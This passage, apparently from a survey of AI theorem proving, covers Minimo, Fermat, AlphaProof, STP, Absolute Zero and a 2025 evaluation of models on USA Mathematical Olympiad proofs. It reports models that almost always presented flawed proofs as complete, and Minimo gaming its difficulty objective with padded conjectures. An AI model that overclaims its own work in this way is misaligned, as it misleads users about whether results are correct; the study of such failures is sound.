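Poesia and colleagues wanted a method that would work for any set of axioms. Their system, Minimo, uses one Transformer, initialized with random weights, to propose conjectures and guide the search for proofs. They tried it on propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory (the study of operations that can be undone, such as rotations). Each round of training has four stages.

**Proposing conjectures.** A random network would write meaningless strings, so a program restricts the network's choices using types, which record what kind of object each expression is. In arithmetic, 0 is a natural number, and S turns any natural number into the next one. After "S(", the program therefore allows only symbols that can begin a natural number, such as 0 or another S, and the network chooses among them. The resulting statement is always well-formed but often false.

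**Searching for proofs.** For each conjecture, the system explores a tree of possible steps, much as AlphaZero explores moves. The proof environment lists the steps that the rules allow, and the network estimates which step to take and whether the current position is likely to lead to a proof. The search examines up to 1,000 positions.

**Relabelling failures.** Suppose the network proposes 2 + 1 = 0. The search for a proof fails because the statement is false, but along the way it may rewrite 2 + 1 as 2 + S(0), then S(2 + 0), then S(2), which is 3. Those steps prove 2 + 1 = 3. The program deletes any unnecessary steps and stores the rest as a successful proof.

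The network trains on the proofs and on the true statements, each labeled by difficulty. The lower the probability the network gave a theorem's proof, the harder the theorem is rated. The hardest tenth of each batch is labeled "hard" and the easiest half "trivial". In the next round, the program prompts the network for hard conjectures. As the network improves, old theorems become easier for it, so it has to propose harder ones.

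Relabelling was essential, because without it the system ended up proposing only easy conjectures in all three fields. At first the search proved only 10 to 20 per cent of the conjectures, and a failure alone gives little information about what to try next. With relabelling, the searches yielded hundreds of new true statements.

Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds with 200 conjectures each. The proofs of the system's own conjectures became longer:

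| Field | Average steps, first and last round | Longest proof, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
| Group theory | 2.67 and 5 | 4 and 9 |
| Propositional logic | 2.75 and 4.21 | 5 and 11 |
| Arithmetic | 2.36 and 3.35 | 4 and 7 |

Longer proofs could mean only that the conjectures were wordier, so the tests on human theorems matter more. Poesia and colleagues used 35 theorems from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook and ten levels of the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to write proofs in Lean. Minimo proved more of them as training went on, although it had never trained on them.

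Only the final version proved that S(n) + m = S(n + m) for all n and m. The axioms define addition by n + 0 = n and n + S(m) = S(n + m), so the proof has to use induction on m. For m = 0, both sides are S(n). If the statement holds for m, then

S(n) + S(m) = S(S(n) + m) = S(S(n + m)) = S(n + S(m)),

so it also holds for S(m). Beginners often choose n for the induction and get stuck. The theorem is elementary, but Minimo found the proof after training only on statements and proofs that it had produced from the axioms. The provers of 2018 to 2021 that learned by practice had mostly depended on statements that people had chosen for them.

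### Why harder conjectures became longer instead of deeper

One of Minimo's first conjectures in group theory was e = e, where e is the element that leaves everything unchanged. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). The proof takes nine steps, but the theorem is hardly more interesting than e = e, because it only adds multiplications by e, which change nothing.

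Minimo's objective was to find statements that were provable but hard for the current network, and adding symbols is an easy way to do that. It also had no lemma library, so every proof started from the axioms. A proved theorem could be used to train the network but not as a step in a later proof.

Proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer. Suppose a property P holds for 0, and that whenever it holds for a number x it also holds for x + 1. The task is to prove that P holds for 2³⁰, about a billion, without using induction. A direct proof goes up one number at a time and needs 2³⁰ steps. With lemmas, the proof can double its stride:

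- Lemma 1: if P holds for x, it holds for x + 2. The proof uses the original rule twice.
- Lemma 2: if P holds for x, it holds for x + 4. The proof uses lemma 1 twice.
- Lemma 3: if P holds for x, it holds for x + 8. The proof uses lemma 2 twice.

Lemma 30 gives the result, after about 60 uses of earlier statements. Ordinary mathematics also depends heavily on reusing earlier results to shorten proofs. The longest proof in Lean's main library has about 600 lines. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a calculation that it would have about 10¹⁰⁴ lines if it were written in basic terms, with every lemma expanded wherever it occurs.

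Each lemma also widens the search by adding an option at every step. With ten options at each step, a 12-step proof means 10¹² possible sequences. If one extra lemma shortens the proof to six steps, the number falls to 11⁶, or about 1.8 million. But a thousand useless lemmas would raise the number for the original proof to 1,010¹², which is more than 10³⁶. A system that builds its own library therefore has to be selective about which lemmas it adds.

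Systems that begin with large language models have also had trouble with pointless complexity. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network and links those with similar meanings. Chen and Li prove that if the network is well connected, a system that proposes conjectures by wandering along the links can grow its stock of proved theorems exponentially. A growing stock is not necessarily useful, so they add a measure that favours a varied set of theorems over many versions of the same one.

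### Fermat

Mathematicians also introduce new concepts, which Minimo could not do. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025) built Fermat, a system that creates definitions as well as conjectures. It has nine rules for making definitions. For example, the rule "exists" turns the relation y = x × z into "there is a z such that y = x × z", which means that x divides y. Another rule counts the objects that satisfy a condition, which here gives the number of divisors of y, and the primes are the numbers with exactly two.

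Four more rules produce conjectures, for instance that one definition implies another. Z3, an existing program, then tries to prove or disprove them. The number of possible definitions grows so fast that Fermat needs a score for how interesting each one is, and it builds mainly on those with high scores.

Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, write small programs that compute such scores. They kept the best programs, asked the model to improve them, and repeated the process 64 times. In one version, the model also collected useful pieces of code that later programs could share. To judge a program, they ran Fermat with it for 60 seconds at a time and counted how many of 180 concepts and statements from a number theory textbook it rediscovered. The averages were:

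| How Fermat scored its definitions | Starting from zero, successor and equality | Starting from basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Preferring definitions made in few steps | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Programs GPT-4o wrote in one attempt | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Programs improved over many rounds | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| The same, with shared pieces of code | 9.6 | 24.0 |

Fermat started from zero, successor and equality and reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the number of divisors. It reached powers and prime numbers when it started from basic arithmetic. It had much more trouble finding the textbook's conjectures. The best programs rated equality too highly, which produced many empty statements, and by the time Fermat discovered the primes, it had accumulated so many other concepts that it could do little with the primes.

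Fermat started with very little mathematics, but people supplied its standard for what is interesting. The textbook determined which discoveries counted, and a model trained on human text generated the scoring programs. Tsoukalas and colleagues also selected the programs using the same 180 items they report results on, so the scores show how well the programs fit one textbook's choices. The result for the simple-definitions rule is in some ways more informative, because that rule nearly doubled the random score without training.

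### Keeping theorems that help with other proofs

A program can also measure a theorem's value by how much it helps to prove other theorems, without consulting a textbook. In *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) added such a measure to Minimo. It is based on how often later proofs reuse a theorem and how much having the theorem raises the probability that the network gives to other proofs. They report that the system produced many theorems that were useful by this measure. They also asked a language model to judge whether the theorems had any value outside the system, but this is weak evidence because a theorem can look useful without helping anyone prove anything.

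Ota and colleagues tested usefulness more directly in June 2026. Their agent works in the three-axiom system described at the beginning. Each action either puts an axiom on a stack of formulas or applies modus ponens to the top two. Whenever the stack contains exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem, and the actions so far are its proof. The agent can therefore learn from a failed attempt, as Minimo does.

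Once random actions have produced some theorems, the agent picks one as a goal and tries to prove it again. Any theorem it reaches, even if it wasn't the goal, joins the collection and supplies training examples for a small Transformer. After 25 rounds, a program uses two tests to choose some theorems as lemmas.

The first test is generality. The theorem (A → B) → (A → B) is just A → A with A → B in place of A, so the program discards it and keeps A → A. The second test prefers theorems that the agent has proved before but cannot reliably prove again. If the agent has had a theorem as its goal n times and succeeded m times, the program estimates its chance of success as

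(m + 1)/(n + 2).

One success in ten attempts gives 2/12, or about 0.17. A single failed attempt gives 1/3, although the observed success rate is zero. The program therefore gives priority to the first theorem, because there is much better evidence that it is difficult.

Each chosen theorem becomes a new action, so the agent can put it on the stack in one step. A new network then learns to use the larger set of actions. Over six such generations, the program added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems, or 38 in total.

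These lemmas let the agent build much longer proofs. An attempt has at most seven actions, enough to put four formulas on the stack and apply modus ponens three times. In the first generation, all four formulas are axioms. In the second, each could be a lemma with a seven-action proof, so the full proof could have 4 × 7 + 3 = 31 actions. By the sixth generation, the same calculation gives a limit of 8,191 actions. Few proofs will come near that limit, but an exhaustive search of the same system had reached only 39.

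### The comparison with GPT-5

The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 test problems from Kleene's textbook. GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to high, proved 7 of the 30.

The agent solved two more problems than GPT-5, but this doesn't show that it is the better prover, and Ota and colleagues don't say that it is. GPT-5 had one attempt at each problem, while the agent's score counts every problem it solved in more than 1.2 million attempts over six generations. GPT-5 also had to answer in an unfamiliar format, a bare list of actions such as "A01 A01 A02 MP MP" for the proof of A → A. The result shows that the problems are hard in this system, and that a small network with no human training data can find proofs for some of them.

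The experiment with the lemmas is more interesting. Ota and colleagues added the agent's theorems to the prompt, and GPT-4o and all the versions of GPT-5 then solved more problems. One problem that GPT-5 had failed to solve without them was A → (¬A → B), which means that if A is true, then assuming "not A" allows any conclusion. With the lemmas it found a proof that used two of them:

- Lemma 1: ¬A → (A → B)
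- Lemma 2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

One way to combine them is:

| Action | Formula placed on the stack |
|---|---|
| Axiom 1 | A → (¬A → A) |
| Lemma 1 | ¬A → (A → B) |
| Lemma 2 | (¬A → (A → B)) → (A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B))) |
| Modus ponens | A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)) |
| Axiom 2 | (A → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B))) → ((A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B))) |
| Modus ponens | (A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)) |
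| Modus ponens | A → (¬A → B) |

Lemma 1 is a well-known law of logic. Lemma 2 is axiom 2 with an unnecessary extra assumption D, and a textbook author would probably leave it out. It is useful in this proof because it brings in A as an assumption, which the proof needs. The agent had selected its lemmas only for generality and difficulty, and they helped a model trained on a great deal of human mathematics. Lemmas from a textbook might have helped as much, but the agent found these without using one.

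### How small the domains are

AlphaGeometry, Minimo and the agent built by Ota and colleagues show that a network can learn to prove theorems without human proofs or problems. People gave the last two little mathematics beyond the axioms and a program that applies the rules, but they designed the training, including the tests for choosing lemmas and the preference for hard conjectures.

This has worked best in unusually simple fields. Given enough time, a truth table can answer any question in propositional logic, and algebraic methods can solve every problem on AlphaGeometry's olympiad test, although some would take far too long. No method can answer every question in arithmetic, where Minimo proved only facts from the first levels of a teaching game.

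It is unclear how much of this is due to scale. Minimo trained for five rounds, and Ota and colleagues' network is tiny by current standards. More computing would certainly yield more theorems, but nearly all would be worthless because the number of possible theorems grows so quickly. Extra computing would help much more if the system could identify which theorems were worth looking for.

### What would lead an agent to theorems that people value

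Barkeshli and colleagues discuss several measures that depend only on the structure of proofs. One of them, which they call efficiency, is

E(P) = m(P) / l(P),

where l(P) is the length of the statement P, and m(P) is the total length of all the statements in its simplest proof. A theorem scores highly if it is short to state but long to prove, since anyone who can quote it saves a lot of work. Fermat's last theorem takes one line and its proof is enormous. By contrast, joining 128 axioms of equal length with "and", in the pairwise way described earlier, takes eight layers of statements, each about as long as the final one, so the efficiency is only about 8. Minimo's padded conjectures would also do badly.

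No program can calculate efficiency in general, because that would require finding the simplest proof. Efficiency is also high for some dull theorems, such as the factorisations of large numbers that Firoiu and colleagues mentioned.

Another measure of a new lemma or definition is how much it shortens everything already known. Suppose a library has 1,000 lines, and using a new 20-line lemma in its proofs shortens them to 900 lines in total. The gain is 1,000 − 900 − 20 = 80 lines. This measure would exclude most padded theorems and factorisations, because other proofs rarely need them. It is close to the tests that Kasriel and colleagues used. But it favours whatever the library already contains, so a system that starts with a dull library might keep refining that same material.

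Another option is to give the agent an endless supply of problems from outside. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest randomly chosen equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. The agent would have to solve each equation or show that it has no such solution. These equations quickly become very hard, so an agent that discovered general theorems about them would do better than one that treated each equation separately. People would still choose the type of problem, but that is far less human data than a textbook contains.

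Barkeshli and colleagues also list ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics on its own. Besides proposing and proving theorems, it should introduce definitions, recognise what is new, select a few results as important and explain why. The most demanding criterion is that it should keep making new discoveries from its own results for as long as it runs. In April 2026 they knew of no system that had achieved this. They had three language models rate earlier systems on the criteria. All three gave Fermat full marks for introducing definitions and Minimo none, but only one gave either system full marks for continued discovery. Ratings by language models deserve little weight, though these agree with the limits that the systems' developers describe.

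All the structural measures assume that a program could detect from the proofs what makes some mathematics valuable. Barkeshli and colleagues think this may be false. People may value the mathematics they do because of how their minds evolved, what their sciences needed and which problems happened to become famous. They write that AI systems would then first have to understand people, which they could do fully only by developing in the physical world. In that case, rules and practice could teach a network to prove theorems, but it would need human data, and perhaps evidence from the physical world, to learn which theorems people would want.

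## 2024 to 2026: reinforcement learning with checked answers, starting from human text

Minimo and the other systems that started from axioms alone stayed within small domains. From 2024, several groups got much further with language models already trained on a great deal of human text. They used reinforcement learning to train these models on problems whose answers a program could check.

### How a checked answer changes the probabilities

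Imitation learning needs a worked solution to every problem. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, contrast this with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs only the problem and a way to check the answer. The model writes its own chain of thought, and training raises the average reward

J = E[r(y, y*)],

where y is the model's answer, y* is the correct one, and r is usually 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Formal proofs don't even need an answer key. In Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, the reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

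Suppose a model has to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and makes four attempts:

| Method | Answer | Attempts | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pairs that each add up to 21 | 210 | 1 | 1 | 25% | 36% |
| Ten pairs that each add up to 20 | 200 | 2 | 0 | 50% | 41% |
| One number at a time, with a slip | 209 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 23% |

The last column comes from comparing each reward with the average. If μ is the mean reward and σ its standard deviation, an attempt with reward r has the advantage

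A = (r − μ)/σ.

Here μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.433, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. This example treats the model as choosing a method with probability proportional to e^s, where s is the method's score. Each attempt adds 0.2 × A to the score of the method it used, so the scores change by +0.35, −0.23 and −0.12. Rescaling the new values of e^s to add up to 1 gives the new probabilities. Zhao and colleagues use the same formula for A, but take the mean and standard deviation over all attempts at one type of task. A real update also changes weights that affect many other problems, so the model may become more likely to use pairs on those too.

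Nobody showed the model the right method, but the model had to try it before training could reinforce it. If all four attempts had failed, or all four had succeeded, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would not have changed. This kind of training therefore works best on problems that the model solves some of the time, and much of the work on these systems has gone into finding such problems.

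An answer key also rewards a faulty argument that happens to end in 210. A proof checker would reject it.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pretrained language model coupled with AlphaZero's learning method. AlphaProof needed far more formal problems to practise on than people had written, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Hubert and colleagues published the full method in *Nature* a year later. A press release about their article, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives the number of formal statements as 80 million, which would be about 80 versions of each problem. A mistranslated problem can still be useful, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as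 prove them.

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes an open prover whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. Like the earlier provers, it applies tactics to open goals, and it searches each resulting goal separately. The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the depth of its tree of steps. For example, an induction whose two cases each take one more tactic has depth 2 and a reward of −2, while three tactics in a row have a reward of −3. Both proofs use three tactics, but the reward favours the one that divides the problem. The network also learns to predict this reward from an unfinished proof, and the search can use the prediction to identify branches that seem close to finished.

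AlphaProof spent weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad proving or disproving millions of problems. It kept training during the contest on self-generated variations of the contest problems. Rute (2024) relays examples that DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli gave in an interview, such as proving a statement only for even numbers, for rational numbers or for numbers below some limit.

The first problem of that olympiad shows why a variant can help. It asks for all real numbers α such that, for every positive whole number n,

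⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. An obvious variant considers only whole-number values of α. The rounding then does nothing, and the sum is αn(n + 1)/2. Dividing by n leaves α(n + 1)/2, which is a whole number for every n exactly when α is even. This turns out to be the answer to the full problem too. What remains is to show that no fractional α works, and a system that has already proved the easy case knows what it is aiming for.

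AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the contest, which only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the contest problems into Lean by hand.

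Combining DeepMind's description with the one that Silver and Sutton give in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the division of labour was roughly this:

| From people | From the system |
|---|---|
| The text used for pretraining | Lean versions of the practice problems |
| About 100,000 formal proofs | About 100 million further proofs |
| About a million problems in ordinary language | Variations of the contest problems |
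| Lean, its library and its definitions | The search for each proof or disproof |
| Lean versions of the contest problems | The answers to the contest problems |

AlphaProof found its own proofs, but people had chosen most of the statements it tried to prove. People contributed much more to AlphaProof than to Minimo, which probably explains why AlphaProof's theorems were worth proving.

AlphaProof is no longer the strongest prover. It proved 50 of a sample of 100 research conjectures that mathematicians had already settled. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose language models a simple way to work with Lean and keep correcting their proofs. The inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash then proved 64 of the same 100 conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78.

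### A small prover with a complete list of its data

The developers of most strong provers have not released their training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much human mathematics went in. NanoProof is an exception. Its network started with random weights and trained on:

- 10 billion tokens of text about mathematics and code
- 258,000 proof steps from Lean's main library
- 96,967 problem statements that other researchers had translated into Lean automatically, which it practised on without proofs

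After reinforcement learning, NanoProof solved 50.8 per cent of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of olympiad and undergraduate problems, with 16 attempts at each. Kripner and Straka estimate that this took less than a ten-thousandth of the computing that AlphaProof used. Two provers that start from large language models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, have scored 88.1 and 99.6 per cent. They also used much more computing, so their higher scores are only weak evidence that training on more text helps.

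Kripner and Straka consider training on human material necessary, because an untrained network cannot suggest enough valid and varied tactics for practice to begin. They did not train a version without it. They tried adding more human data of a similar kind, 64 million tokens of Lean code from public repositories, and saw no improvement.

As with AlphaProof, a program called a matchmaker chooses the practice problems. After several attempts at each one, it chooses less often the theorems that the prover always proves and those it has never proved. This keeps the practice useful, but only while the collection still has suitable problems.

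### STP

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) report that at one point their model could prove about 11 per cent of a large set of statements. Only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the others succeeded, so nearly all of that computing produced nothing for the model to learn from.

Their Self-play Theorem Prover makes up additional problems. One language model both proposes and proves them, in rounds:

1. The model receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related conjecture.
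2. The same model makes many attempts to prove each conjecture, along with the unproved statements in a human-derived collection.
3. Lean checks the attempts, and the correct proofs become training examples for proving.
4. A conjecture becomes a training example for conjecturing if its proof uses the lemma and at most a quarter of the attempts succeeded, but at least one did. The conjecture must also pass some filters for elegance.

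A conjecture that the model proves in 3 out of 20 attempts would pass the difficulty test, but one it proves in 12 would be too easy. As the prover improves, harder conjectures begin to pass the test. The model proved at least 47 per cent of its conjectures, so practice on them gave it far more successes than practice on the remaining human problems.

In the main experiment, the model made 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs. By the end it had proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems translated into Lean. The best earlier result, from practice without conjectures, was 13.2 per cent. These are statements the model trained on, although nobody gave it their proofs. On separate tests with 3,200 attempts per problem, it proved 65.0 per cent of MiniF2F but only 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam, a hard undergraduate competition. (In 2026,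 GPT-5.5 solved 670 of 672 in the experiments by Moalla and colleagues.)

The method resembles Minimo, which also proposed conjectures at the edge of its ability, but STP started from a pretrained prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Dong and Ma then used theorems from human-written libraries to teach it to make conjectures. In each example, the model was given a lemma and a theorem, and had to produce a later theorem from the same file whose proof used the same lemma.

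This did not entirely prevent the drift towards pointless complexity that affected Minimo. Chen and Li interpret the elegance filters as a remedy for artificially complicated conjectures. Onda and colleagues report that STP's conjectures also tend to cluster around a few topics, even when its starting theorems are varied. They doubt that simple filters can capture elegance.

Their own system stays closer to human mathematics. They asked OpenAI's o3 to write variations on the theorems in 40 files of Lean's library, which gave 12,289 conjectures. Lean could read 10,950 of them, and 4,130 of those were new, meaning that no library theorem or earlier conjecture settled them at once. Well over half of the readable statements were therefore not new, even though o3 is a strong model and was told to produce something different. An automatic tactic failed to prove 3,776 of the new statements, some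 of which may be false.

### When the number of proved theorems grows exponentially

The theorem that Chen and Li proved in June 2026, about systems that wander along links between similar theorems, gives conditions under which a loop like STP's keeps expanding. In each round, the system moves from theorems it can already prove to random neighbours, tries to prove those, and trains on the results. The proof needs five assumptions:

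1. The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
2. Training works on familiar material. After training on enough theorems from some source, the prover succeeds at least a fraction p of the time on all but a small share ε of theorems from that source.
3. Neighbours are about equally hard. For any prover, the success rates on two linked theorems differ by at most p/2.
4. A program can list the neighbours of any theorem.
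5. The network is infinite and well connected, though each theorem has finitely many neighbours. For a system that picks neighbours with equal probability, this means that there is a constant κ such that, for every finite set of theorems, the total number of links at its members is at most κ times the number of links leading out of the set. (The total counts a link inside the set twice, once for each end.)

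The argument depends mostly on the third assumption. Under it, a prover with a success rate of p on one theorem has a rate of at least p/2 on each neighbouring theorem, so it will soon prove each neighbour by trying repeatedly.

If ε is less than 1/(2κ²), the number of theorems the prover can prove with a success rate of at least p after t rounds is, with high probability, at least

C × [(1 − ε)/(1 − 1/(2κ²))]^(2t),

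where C depends on the starting theorems and the network. Imagine a network in which every theorem has four neighbours and no chain of links leads back to its start. More than half of the links at any finite set then lead out of it, so κ = 2 will do. With ε = 0.05, the bracket is 0.95/0.875, or about 1.086, and the lower bound grows by about 18 per cent a round. After 100 rounds it is 14 million times as large.

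If the theorems form a single line, each linked only to the one before and the one after, then only two links lead out of any stretch the prover has mastered, however long. The prover can therefore extend its knowledge only at the two ends. No value of κ meets the theorem's condition in this case, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

Real mathematics may not satisfy the assumptions, because a small change to a problem can greatly affect whether a neural network solves it. The integration network that Welleck and colleagues tested could integrate 26x⁴² but not 53x⁴² on its first try. Chen and Li allow any choice of links that meets the third assumption, so these two problems need not be linked. But with fewer links, the problems may no longer be well connected, and a program may have trouble finding the links that remain.

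An increase in the number of theorems proved is weak evidence of their value, so Chen and Li measure variety by counting the theorems within a few links of any that the prover can prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's are all in the same cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second has more unproved theorems within a few links. Variety seems a better target than difficulty alone, though the measure still depends on the links reflecting real similarities between proofs.

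### Absolute Zero and its pretrained models

Zhao and colleagues, in May 2025, went further than STP by removing the collection of human problems from the practice stage. Their system invents short computer programs and sets itself three kinds of task. Take a program that squares a number and adds 1:

- In deduction, the model gets the program and the input 3, and has to give the output, 10.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output 10, and has to find an input. Both 3 and −3 count as correct.
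- In induction, it gets some inputs and outputs, such as 1 → 2, 2 → 5 and 3 → 10, with a short description, and has to write the program.

Running the programs gives the correct answers and checks the model's attempts. The same model proposes the tasks, and its reward for a proposal is 1 minus the average success rate, or 0 if all attempts succeed or all fail. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a task the model solves once and 0.25 for one it solves six times.

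Zhao and colleagues call this training with "zero data", which here means no human-made tasks, answers or solutions during the final stage of training. The only example they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say that even this was unnecessary. But their algorithm starts from a pretrained language model, which has already trained on a very large amount of human text and code.

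The choice of pretrained model had a large effect. The table gives average scores on six sets of human mathematics problems, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 18.8 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 23.9 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 20.2 | 43.0 |

Practice on invented programs improved the models' mathematics. Two other groups had trained the same Qwen2.5-7B on human mathematics problems. The model trained on 8,500 problems scored 38.5, and the one trained on 57,000 scored 41.6. So practice on invented programs helped about as much as the smaller human set.

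But Llama gained only 3.4 points from the same kind of practice, and its final score was far below the starting score of any Qwen model. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B are similar in size, so most of the difference probably comes from pretraining. However, a model's starting mathematics score does not reliably predict its gain, since the largest Qwen model started with one of the lower scores in its family and finished with the highest.

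### Silver and Sutton's case for experience

Silver and Sutton expect data generated by practice to far exceed human data eventually. They argue that a system trained to imitate human reasoning inherits the errors of its time. A system trained on reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago might have explained them by Newton's mechanics. To correct such errors, a system has to act, make predictions and check whether they hold. In their account, language models gained breadth by learning from human text but lost the ability of AlphaZero and similar programs to discover knowledge for themselves.

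Mathematics suits this argument unusually well because a proof checker can test ideas that no human has had. AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human proof it started with, but this ratio doesn't measure how much each source contributed. Human proofs mainly helped the HOL Light prover get started, and all the later practice could likewise depend on a small amount of human data.

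Silver and Sutton's argument is about where further progress will come from, and AlphaProof supports it reasonably well. They do not claim that practice has to start from nothing. AlphaProof is weaker evidence that a system can do without human text, since AlphaProof, STP and Absolute Zero all started from it.

### New ability or better use of an old one

Reinforcement learning might teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. It might also just make the model choose more often a solution that it could already have produced. To separate these, researchers compare a model before and after training, and allow both versions many attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

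1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose the original model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B. The average success rates would be:

| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this kind of training on a range of tasks. The trained models did much better on the first try and were still ahead with few attempts, but the originals caught up and often solved more problems when both had many. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly draws out solutions that pretraining had already made possible, and can narrow the range of problems a model solves. Absolute Zero's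 results don't contradict this, because Zhao and colleagues scored only one answer to each problem.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, with many attempts, a model can sometimes reach the right final answer through bad reasoning. Second, the result looks different for formal proofs, which rule this out. On MiniF2F, Dong and Ma's model stayed ahead of the DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 models at every number of attempts they compared.

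The other difficulty is with the idea of a solution that the original model "could already have produced". A language model gives nearly every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts it could produce almost any proof. The useful measure is how many attempts it would take. If a proof has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1, it needs about ten billion attempts on average. If practice on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, it needs about three. For any practical purpose, the model can now prove something it could not prove before, even if one could describe the change as drawing out an old ability.

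*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) tests whether models can learn to combine skills. The researchers made up functions that transform strings of letters and gave them meaningless names, so the model could not have seen them in pretraining. The model first learned what each function did. It then practised applying one function to the result of another, and was rewarded only for correct final answers. Afterwards it could also solve problems that combined more functions than any it had practised on. Practice on single functions did not have this effect, and neither did imitating correct solutions to the two-function problems.

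This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add a general skill, at least in a simple setting. In the "mirage" experiments described earlier, models that learned by imitation failed on a new combination of just two operations. Here practice seems to have taught the model to combine functions, which imitation did not. These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues if training often doesn't require new combinations. A model that can already solve many of its practice problems gets most of its reward by choosing known solutions more reliably.

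In both cases the model had the basic pieces before reinforcement learning began. For mathematics, pretraining supplied most of them, and the experiments on AlphaProof, STP and Absolute Zero did not measure how much of that pretraining could have been replaced by practice. A direct test would pretrain two otherwise identical models, one without any mathematics, then give both the same practice with a proof checker. Removing the mathematics would be difficult, since computer code, recipes and news reports all contain arithmetic and "if … then" reasoning. Comparing Llama and Qwen is a poor substitute for this test, because the two differ in many other ways.

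## 2025 to 2026: language models from olympiad proofs to the Riemann hypothesis

Training on checked answers made language models very good at contest problems that ask for a number. Proofs are harder, because a correct conclusion counts for little if the argument for it fails. In spring 2025 the best models were still bad at writing proofs. By the end of 2026, language models had written proofs that settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

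### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave eleven reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, starting within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times. The judges had all competed for places on national olympiad teams, and two of them marked each solution. A solution could earn up to seven points, with partial credit for real progress, so the maximum total was 42. The table gives average scores for six of the models:

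| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 4 | Total out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The top four models earned nearly all their points on Problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. Three of those four were released after the problems were public, so their training data could have included solutions. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks.

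The models rarely made mistakes in algebra. More often they took a step that did not follow, or treated the crucial step as trivial without proving it. Many models used the same wrong approach in all four attempts, and the models almost always presented the problem as solved.

Problem 5 shows two other typical errors. It asks for which positive whole numbers k the quantity

[C(n, 0)^k + C(n, 1)^k + … + C(n, n)^k] / (n + 1)

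is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2 this is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is 4/3, 2, 10/3 and 6 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. It is never whole when k is odd, so this one case rules out all odd k. The hard part is proving that every even k works for every n. Trying more values of n cannot do this, but the models often checked a few small cases and asserted the general claim. One model, QwQ, correctly concluded that all even numbers satisfy the condition, then gave "2" as its final answer. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single answer in a box.

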